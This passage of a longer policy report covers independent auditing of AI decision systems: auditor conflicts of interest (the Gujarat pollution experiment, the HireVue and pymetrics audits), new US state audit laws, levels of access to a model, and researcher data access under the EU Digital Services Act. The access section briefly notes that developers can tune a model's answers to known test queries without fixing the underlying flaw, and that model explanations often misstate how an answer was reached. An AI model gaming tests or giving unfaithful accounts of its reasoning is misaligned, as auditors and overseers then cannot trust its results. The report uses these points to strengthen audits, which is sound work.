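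False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The second and third rows show that auditors had been cheating under the old system by reporting readings just below the limit for most plants, where they attract little attention. In the back-checks for airborne particles, 59% of readings were above the limit. The practice became less common under the new system but did not stop.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported less compliance at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the change.

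About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

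Honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, because the regulator was most likely to act on their results. The share of readings within the legal limit therefore barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

Gujarat adopted a version of the system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the factories pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The audited company still pays, but it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price. The evaluation funder 3ie attributes the reform partly to broad agreement, even among the factories and auditors, that the old system wasn't working.

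### What carries over to AI

AI developers and deployers typically hire and pay their own auditors, as audited companies did under Gujarat's old system. The experiment suggests that replacing bad auditors with good ones would not be enough, because the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules. Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, the experiment can't show which rule had the most effect. However, auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

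Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, back-checks and random assignment depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money without doing better work. If they were back-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Random assignment with too low a fee would still encourage them to skip the work.

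The main difference is that a second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring again ten days later, while a forecast can't be checked until the system is in use. AI auditors are also more likely to choose convenient assumptions than to invent data, and such choices are harder to detect and may not be deliberate.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they forecast whether a borrower will repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Payment can evidently influence professional forecasts, even in an industry with far more experience than AI auditing.

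Back-checks could still work for parts of an outcome audit. A second team could repeat the replay of past cases, recount the baseline and call some of the people the auditor interviewed. It could also make its own forecast from the same evidence before seeing the auditor's, and a large gap between the two would show which assumptions to question. If a regulator back-checked a fifth of audits, and each back-check cost as much as the original audit, the average cost of a $60,000 audit would rise to $72,000.

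A bonus for accuracy is harder to design. A regulator could hold back part of the auditor's fee until the first year's results arrive, but if the forecast stops the launch, there will be no results to check it against. The auditor would need to receive the full fee in that case, or recommending a stop would cost them money.

### HireVue and the sentence it quoted

ORCAA's 2020 audit of HireVue led to a dispute over scope and publicity. ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, prebuilt assessments for people early in their careers. It said the audit was not comprehensive and that this use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It also accepted HireVue's assurances about which promised improvements the company had made.

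In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). Those words are in ORCAA's report, but the announcement also called the audited use "representative", a description the report had avoided.

Accounts differ on who narrowed the audit's scope. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, says in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company was open to any kind of audit, that ORCAA asked to focus on a single use, and that HireVue did not limit ORCAA's access. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told the reporter that she couldn't comment, so the public has only HireVue's account of the negotiations.

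HireVue told critics that it had made the report public and that its announcement specified the scenario. But according to the German Marshall Fund, readers had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to get the report from HireVue's website. That agreement might make a journalist hesitate to publish the qualifications, even though the favourable sentence was easy to repeat.

The German Marshall Fund cites the case as an example of the risk of "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company uses an inadequate audit to give false assurance that it follows laws or norms. This can happen even if the auditor is honest, because a company can overstate what a careful but narrow audit covered. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, criticised HireVue for this, calling ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but saying that turning it into marketing undermined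 the whole field.

Auditors can also be harsh on the companies that pay them. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Civil rights groups had pushed for the audit and were waiting for the result, so a gentle report would have damaged the auditors' credibility. Facebook then said it would not make every change the auditors recommended.

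### Pymetrics and the university

Pymetrics, which screens job candidates for employers, hired a team at Northeastern University in 2020. The contract set a price of $104,465 in three nearly equal instalments, the last due within 30 days of the completion date. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe the payment as made up front and not contingent on their findings. The last instalment was tied to completing the work, so not all of the fee was up front, but that is different from tying it to whether the client liked the result.

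The team had other protections. It did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests it would run, and it kept the right to publish, although a nondisclosure agreement covered the company's code and data. The lead auditor's website includes the contract and a lightly redacted report, so outsiders can check the terms and see that the last instalment came late.

Christo Wilson, who led the team, could see the code only after promising not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics. A salaried professor can accept such a condition fairly easily, but a commercial auditor that agreed not to work for its client's competitors would lose much of its market and depend more heavily on that client.

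The audit's scope was narrow in a different way from HireVue's. The team mainly checked whether the code correctly applied the four-fifths rule for selection rates as pymetrics' own documentation described. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the academic paper on the audit, has eight authors, four from the university and four from pymetrics. Readers can tell from the author list that the company was involved, but not which sentences it influenced.

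Brookings considers the pymetrics audit much more thorough than HireVue's and notes that the pymetrics auditors had other sources of income, but two cases can't show that this income caused the difference. Which audit seems more thorough also depends on what an audit is for. Wilson's team examined pymetrics' source code and data. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's, but it interviewed people who represented candidates. Neither team estimated how many capable applicants an employer would reject compared with its previous procedure. HR Brew (2022) reports that the pymetrics audit did not test whether the scores predict job performance, and that the company had a separate study under review.

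A 2026 study, reported by Fortune (2026), examined more than 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics' algorithms. It found that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the results would trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. The 2020 audit mainly checked whether the code followed a stated procedure, so these findings don't prove it wrong.

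A commercial audit of the pymetrics software three years later had a similar limit. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), the lead auditor gives an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing.

### The new state laws

California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law lets these organizations accept "reasonable market rates" from the company they assess but forbids any fee that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must also reach their conclusions free from the company's control.

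The ban on fees tied to results stops the crudest form of influence, but a company can still choose a lenient verifier and rehire it the next year. Gujarat's factories got favourable readings without paying a formal bonus. The law leaves room for the state to write stronger criteria, because it requires the state to consider whether verifiers manage conflicts of interest.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that SB 813 is voluntary. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, but an audit can help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If a patient sued an insurer over a denied claim, for example, the insurer could present its audit as evidence that it took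 care, and the patient could respond that the auditor never looked at appeals.

This is a sensible compromise. Companies would pay well for lenient audits if an audit settled the case, and would have less reason to commission one if courts ignored it. But the provision refers to whether an audit took place, so its effect will depend heavily on how closely judges examine the audit's scope and assumptions.

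The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these duties.

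An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary contains neither ban, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job with a client right after giving it a favourable report.

Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It mainly addresses catastrophic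 risks. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

None of these laws by itself requires an outcome audit of an ordinary decision system. An insurer can start using a claims tool in California or Illinois without anyone outside the company forecasting what will happen to claimants. The audits SB 813 defines cover internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law.

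The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. To avoid these failures, an outcome audit would have to examine staff and appeals as well as software and start from what claimants or workers could lose, and companies would have to get no legal protection from an audit that did neither. Independence helps mostly with the third problem, because an auditor with no ties to the company can still overlook important causes and harms.

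### Is reputation enough?

Defenders of letting companies pay their own AI auditors can point to accounting, where this has long been the practice. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. A firm that could be ruined by one bad audit has a strong reason to be careful. Some AI auditors do protect their reputations. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down clients who demanded to review her audit before its release.

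Arthur Andersen is an awkward example, though, because the risk of collapse didn't stop it from approving the accounts. Concern for reputation also restrains auditors only if people find out about bad audits. A company that hides its debts may go bankrupt, which draws scrutiny to its auditor. As Brookings points out, companies don't fail because their algorithms discriminate, and the harm falls on individuals who may never learn of it.

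In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but false reporting was still widespread.

Professional rules can help by limiting an auditor's choices. Accountants have detailed standards and can face lawsuits if they negligently miss a fraud. Without similar standards for forecasts, an AI auditor who always picks the most favourable plausible assumption breaks no professional rule.

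### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The client no longer pays the auditor directly | Somebody has to set the fee, and too low a fee encourages poor work |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | The regulator has to know who is competent, and may go easy on government systems |
| Rotation | Auditor and client don't grow close over many years | Each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning |
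| Liability | Careless or false reports become expensive | Auditors may hedge every forecast or refuse difficult work |
| Publication | Outsiders can check the assumptions | Companies may avoid voluntary audits, and some details are trade secrets |

The evidence is strongest for pooled fees and outside assignment, but only when combined with back-checks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform in Gujarat cost $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits. AI audits would be harder to organise this way, because different decisions call for different expertise. A regulator could keep a separate list of qualified teams for each type of decision and choose from it at random, though this would achieve little where only one or two teams are qualified.

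Rotating auditors seems the weakest remedy. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same factory, but they still misreported on a large scale because the next auditor also wanted the factory's business. Rotation is even less useful for an audit that happens once, before launch.

Auditors' liability needs careful limits. The German Marshall Fund warns that fear of lawsuits could make auditors' work useless if the standards are unclear. Punishing auditors for honest forecasts that turn out wrong would be unfair, and would probably lead them to give ranges too wide to be useful. Liability makes more sense for misrepresenting the work itself, such as by reporting interviews that never took place or concealing a known flaw in the data.

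Publishing the audit is the cheapest remedy and the one best suited to forecasts. If an auditor publishes an assumed correction rate of 40%, an advice charity that handles appeals can object that it is far too high. The report should also state who chose the auditor, who set the scope, what the fee was and what other business the auditor and the company have done together. Pymetrics' contract shows that a company can disclose most of this without revealing its code.

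However, strict rules can reduce the number of voluntary audits. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear finding a problem their client can't fix. Mandatory publication would make those lawyers more nervous. For systems that affect many people, this is an argument for making the audit compulsory as well, so that a company can't avoid discovering problems by declining an audit.

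A company that wants a credible audit today can give up some control over it without waiting for a regulator. German employers do this when they pay for an expert whom the works council must also accept. Insurance claimants have no such council, but an insurer could let a patients' organisation choose from three qualified auditors. The insurer could also pay the fee into a third party's account before work starts and sign away its right to stop publication.

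## What access does an auditor need?

Even an independent auditor depends on the company for evidence. Debate has mostly focused on access to the model, but an outcome auditor often learns more from the people affected and from the deployer's files, such as appeal records and staffing plans.

### Levels of access to a model

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

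- **Black-box:** the auditor submits inputs and sees the outputs, like any user of a public chatbot.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer.
- **White-box:** the auditor sees everything inside the model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets material about the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results and details of deployment.

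An auditor with only outside-the-box access could read every document about a model but could not run it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who can see the parameters can also inspect each component.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a company that makes 600,000 decisions a year could still make up to 600 errors.

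Queries can also mislead an auditor, because a developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't solve this, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

White-box access allows stronger tests. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can look for pandering in a sample of answers, but finding none proves little. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state differs at all between conservative and liberal users. Casper and colleagues point out that finding no difference is much better evidence that the model won't pander.

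Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide what to test. If the auditor learns that the developer used judgements from an unrepresentative group of people as training data, they know which biases to look for.

Much of this evidence comes from research on deliberate attacks against image and language models, where one rare failure can matter a great deal. It is less relevant to a credit-scoring model with twenty inputs, which an auditor can test on every applicant from the past year.

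### When queries are enough

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and sometimes all an auditor needs. Queries test the finished model, while training data and design documents can't show how it will behave, because developers can build very different models from the same data by the same procedure. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, cost relatively little, and let an auditor repeat a test after the developer changes the model.

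New York City's bias audit law concerns selection rates, so an auditor with a realistic set of applicants can estimate those rates from a hiring tool's outputs and may not need access to its internal workings.

Cen and Alur accept that an auditor can't learn a developer's intentions or reasons by querying its system. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave five times as much weight to emoji reactions, such as an angry face, as to a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify it.

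The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. For an outcome audit, queries usually tell the auditor enough about the model, because the auditor mainly needs to know what it will recommend in the deployer's cases. White-box access is worth insisting on when a rare failure could kill someone or when people have a strong reason to attack the system. Even when using only queries, the auditor has to confirm that the company has provided the version it will use.

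### Who loses when evidence is missing?

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, much as a criminal trial does. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with a requirement, a company can benefit from withholding evidence.

Suppose a vendor has results for 8,000 valid insurance claims from an earlier customer but gives the auditor only 200. Four of the 200 ended in a lasting wrongful denial, a rate of 2%, compared with 1.5% under the new customer's staff. Even if the tool's true rate were 1.5%, chance would produce four or more such denials about 35% of the time, so the auditor can't reject the presumption that the tool is no worse than the staff. If the rate is also 2% in the full records, they contain 160 such denials, compared with 120 expected at 1.5%, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

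If the auditor instead presumes that the tool is worse until the evidence shows otherwise, 200 claims are too few to overturn that presumption, and a vendor with good results has a reason to hand over all 8,000. Small deployers may never have enough cases to prove that a system is harmless, so this presumption makes more sense for large deployers and for vendors that hold many customers' results.

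### What an outcome audit needs besides the model

The table links the main questions in an outcome audit to the access they require.

| Question | Access required | What the auditor can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and what else did the deployer consider? | The business case, purchase documents and the people who approved them | Whether the software's target is a plausible proxy for the stated purpose |
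| What will it recommend? | Queries to the version the deployer will use | How similar products behave |
| Why does it fail, and could a rare input break it? | Parameters, training data, the developer's own tests | How often it fails on the inputs tested |
| Who will fall below the cut-off? | Decision thresholds and screening rules | The results at several possible thresholds |
| How do people fare now? | Past decisions and their results | A wide range based on similar organisations |
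| How many wrongful decisions will appeals correct? | Appeal records and a sample of refusals that nobody appealed | How many they would have to correct for the system to beat the baseline |
| Will staff catch mistakes? | Staffing plans, performance targets, observation of staff | A range from no mistakes caught to the best rate seen elsewhere |
| Can the deployer change or stop the system? | The contract with the vendor | Only what the deployer says |
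| What does a wrongful decision do to someone? | Contact with affected people | Direct financial losses, but not stress or lost time |

A staffing plan can matter more than anything inside the model. Suppose an insurer has ten people to review 30,000 proposed denials a year, and each works 1,500 hours. They have 30 minutes per case. If the insurer plans to keep only two reviewers after launch, they will have six minutes per case, and the auditor should expect them to catch far fewer mistakes.

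The business case shows where the deployer expects to save money. If an insurer's business case includes savings from paying fewer valid claims, the insurer expects more wrongful denials, whatever it says about accuracy. The contract may show that the vendor receives a share of the savings, or that the deployer can't end the agreement for five years.

The auditor should choose whom to interview. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits that missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews. It also cites a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. An auditor who watches claims staff on one announced day may see unusually careful reviews.

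### Demographic data the company doesn't have

A company may not know its applicants' race or sex, and some applicants prefer not to say. New York City's rules forbid auditors from inferring this information, as Cen and Alur note, so the comparison excludes people whose race or sex is unknown.

Inferring applicants' sex can hide a real disparity. In an earlier example, an employer selected 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose the auditor has to guess each applicant's sex from their first name and is wrong for one in five applicants of each sex, whether or not they were selected. The group labelled "men" then contains 800 men, of whom 160 were selected, and 200 women, of whom 30 were selected. Its selection rate is 19%, and the rate for the group labelled "women" is 16%. The ratio rises to 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold, although the employer's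 decisions are the same.

If the auditor knows the error rate, they can correct for it. Here the mistakes shrink the gap from five percentage points to three, so the auditor divides the measured gap by 0.6. But this works only if the mistakes are unrelated to selection. If a method recognises mainly members of an ethnic group with distinctive names, and the hiring tool treats these people worse than the rest of the group, the method will exaggerate the disparity for the whole group.

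A better approach is to ask a sample of applicants for their demographic details and send the answers to the auditor, not the employer. Some people won't reply, so the auditor should also report how much they would have to differ from those who did to change the result. Another option is to submit paired applications that differ only in the name, as in correspondence studies. This requires no demographic records, but it can't reveal a disadvantage that comes from something else, such as a career break.

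### A vendor that withholds the model from its customer

Deployers often buy software that they are not allowed to inspect. If the deployer can submit cases to the software, the auditor can still replay past decisions or run a silent trial, because both require only the software's outputs.

If the vendor won't let outsiders query the model freely, it can run the auditor's tests itself. Raji and colleagues report that the US standards institute NIST compares face-recognition products in a similar way, with companies running their own models through an interface that NIST specifies. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real model and data.

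A vendor that refuses all of this is selling a system whose effects nobody can forecast. The customer has the most leverage before signing, so it should write auditor access into the contract. If the vendor still refuses, the customer should buy something else or keep its existing procedure.

### Private records and changing systems

Records of past decisions can contain medical histories, debts and criminal records. The auditor rarely needs names, and often doesn't need to take the records away. The deployer can keep them on its own computers, run the auditor's code there and return only totals. To protect individuals, it may also hide small counts, but this can conceal the groups that fare worst. In New York City's sample bias audit, a rule that hid counts below ten would hide the number of Asian women who scored above the median, which was three. The auditor should be able to see such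 figures in a secure room even if the public can't.

A system may change after the audit, so besides recording the configuration, the auditor needs notice of later changes and the right to repeat the tests. A company's assurance that it has fixed a problem is a poor substitute for testing again. According to Raji and colleagues, repeated audits showed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements continued to discriminate after the company had said it would stop.

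### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets or personal data, or help someone steal a model. The risk is real, but other industries manage similar ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or through an interface that runs tests without letting anyone copy the parameters.

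Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. But even limited technical access can reveal more than it seems to, because an outsider can reconstruct a model's parameters from some combinations of its internal values. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to challenge specific requests for access and have someone else decide.

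The security objection is strongest for a model's parameters, which an outcome auditor seldom needs. It is much weaker for appeal records and staffing plans, which may be commercially sensitive but would not let anyone copy the product.

A confidentiality agreement should protect confidential details without allowing the company to suppress the findings. The US Food and Drug Administration examines confidential material about a medical device and then publishes a summary of the device's safety and effectiveness. An auditor's contract could similarly let the company remove trade secrets from the public report but not change its conclusions, with an arbitrator to settle disputes.

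Cost is a better objection. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found publicly traded US companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with one financial reporting law. Most of the documents an outcome auditor needs already exist, so providing them is cheap. Re-examining a sample of denials and interviewing claimants costs more, which is another reason for small deployers to share the work.

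### A proposed system for outside auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare audits in fields such as finance, food safety and medicine. In every system they examined, auditors had some access to confidential information, while outside auditors of AI often had none. They consider this the greatest weakness of AI auditing and propose a system with several parts:

- A national database collects complaints about algorithms and helps regulators decide what to audit.
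- An oversight board sets standards and vets auditors, who may include journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics.
- A regulator or accreditation body chooses the auditor, or a central fund pays, to limit conflicts of interest.
- Vetted auditors get access suited to the scope of their audit, through an intermediary if necessary.
- A register holds all audit reports and makes summaries available.

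Complaints come too late for the first deployer of a system, but they could help later ones. If claimants at one insurer report that a tool's notices are incomprehensible, an auditor working for the next insurer knows what to check. The database would still miss many problems, because some groups complain less than others. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets to a city hotline.

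Outside researchers also need legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. The face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it. Christian Sandvig, who helped develop the idea of algorithm audits, joined a campaign against using US anti-hacking law to block research that collects data from websites.

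Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could help define the limited conditions under which an auditor is liable. An auditor who sold a company's information to competitors or ignored security rules could lose their accreditation, while one who followed the standards would have some protection. This protection would help most after launch, when outsiders can test a public system. Before launch, the people most at risk are often the deployer's own staff, so an audit law should also protect employees who tell an auditor how a system will really be used.

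### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to give outsiders a legal right to data from large online platforms. Voluntary access had proved unreliable. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. It covers systems already in use, but it shows how access can work when a law grants it. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data. For non-public data, such as records of what users saw or which posts moderators removed, they must first convince a national regulator that they meet seven conditions. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Coimisiún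 na Meán, the Irish media regulator that handles most large platforms, lists these conditions, which include independence from commercial interests, adequate data security, a request no larger than the research needs, and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying with a colleague for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full-time at universities, they had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and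 security staff from the start.

The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises a lecture in which the social scientist Katrin Weller said that none had succeeded by mid-September. Weller also said that the platforms' catalogues of available data were superficial, so researchers have to guess what to ask for.

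Enforcement has gone further for public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission fined X and stated in its decision that platforms can't refuse researchers access to such data solely because the researchers have no institutional affiliation.

Strict checks are reasonable for data about millions of people's political views. But a platform loses nothing while researchers wait, and an outcome auditor with three months until launch couldn't spend four months on a request that ends in rejection. A law on outcome audits could forbid launch until the auditor has the necessary records, which would give the company a reason to provide them quickly. The law should also require the company to list the records it holds, so that the auditor knows what to request.

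### What to report when a company refuses access

The auditor should list each request the company refused, the reason it gave and the conclusions the refusal affects. As Casper and colleagues argue, readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. Privacy law may forbid the company to share a record, so a refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding something. But the auditor shouldn't present the company's own summary of a withheld record as a finding.

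If the missing information couldn't change the conclusion, the auditor only needs to report that it is missing. For example, an auditor who can't see a model's parameters can still report that the model wrongly rejected a third of qualified applicants in a replay.

If the missing information could change the estimate, the auditor should widen the range. In the earlier insurance example, the staff leave 120 people a year with a lasting wrongful denial, and the auditor expects the tool to wrongly deny 180 to 220 claims. Suppose the insurer refuses to share its appeal records, and comparable insurers correct between 10% and 50% of wrongful denials. The number of lasting denials could then be from 90 to 198.

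That range is too wide to show whether the tool is better than the staff, so the auditor should not conclude that it is. The auditor can still report that, for the tool to match the staff, the insurer would have to correct 33% of wrongful denials if there are 180 and 45% if there are 220. The insurer could settle the question by releasing its appeal records.

If the company also withholds the software's output and its past decisions, the auditor has no basis for a forecast. The auditor should say so in writing and refuse to let the company call the work an outcome audit.
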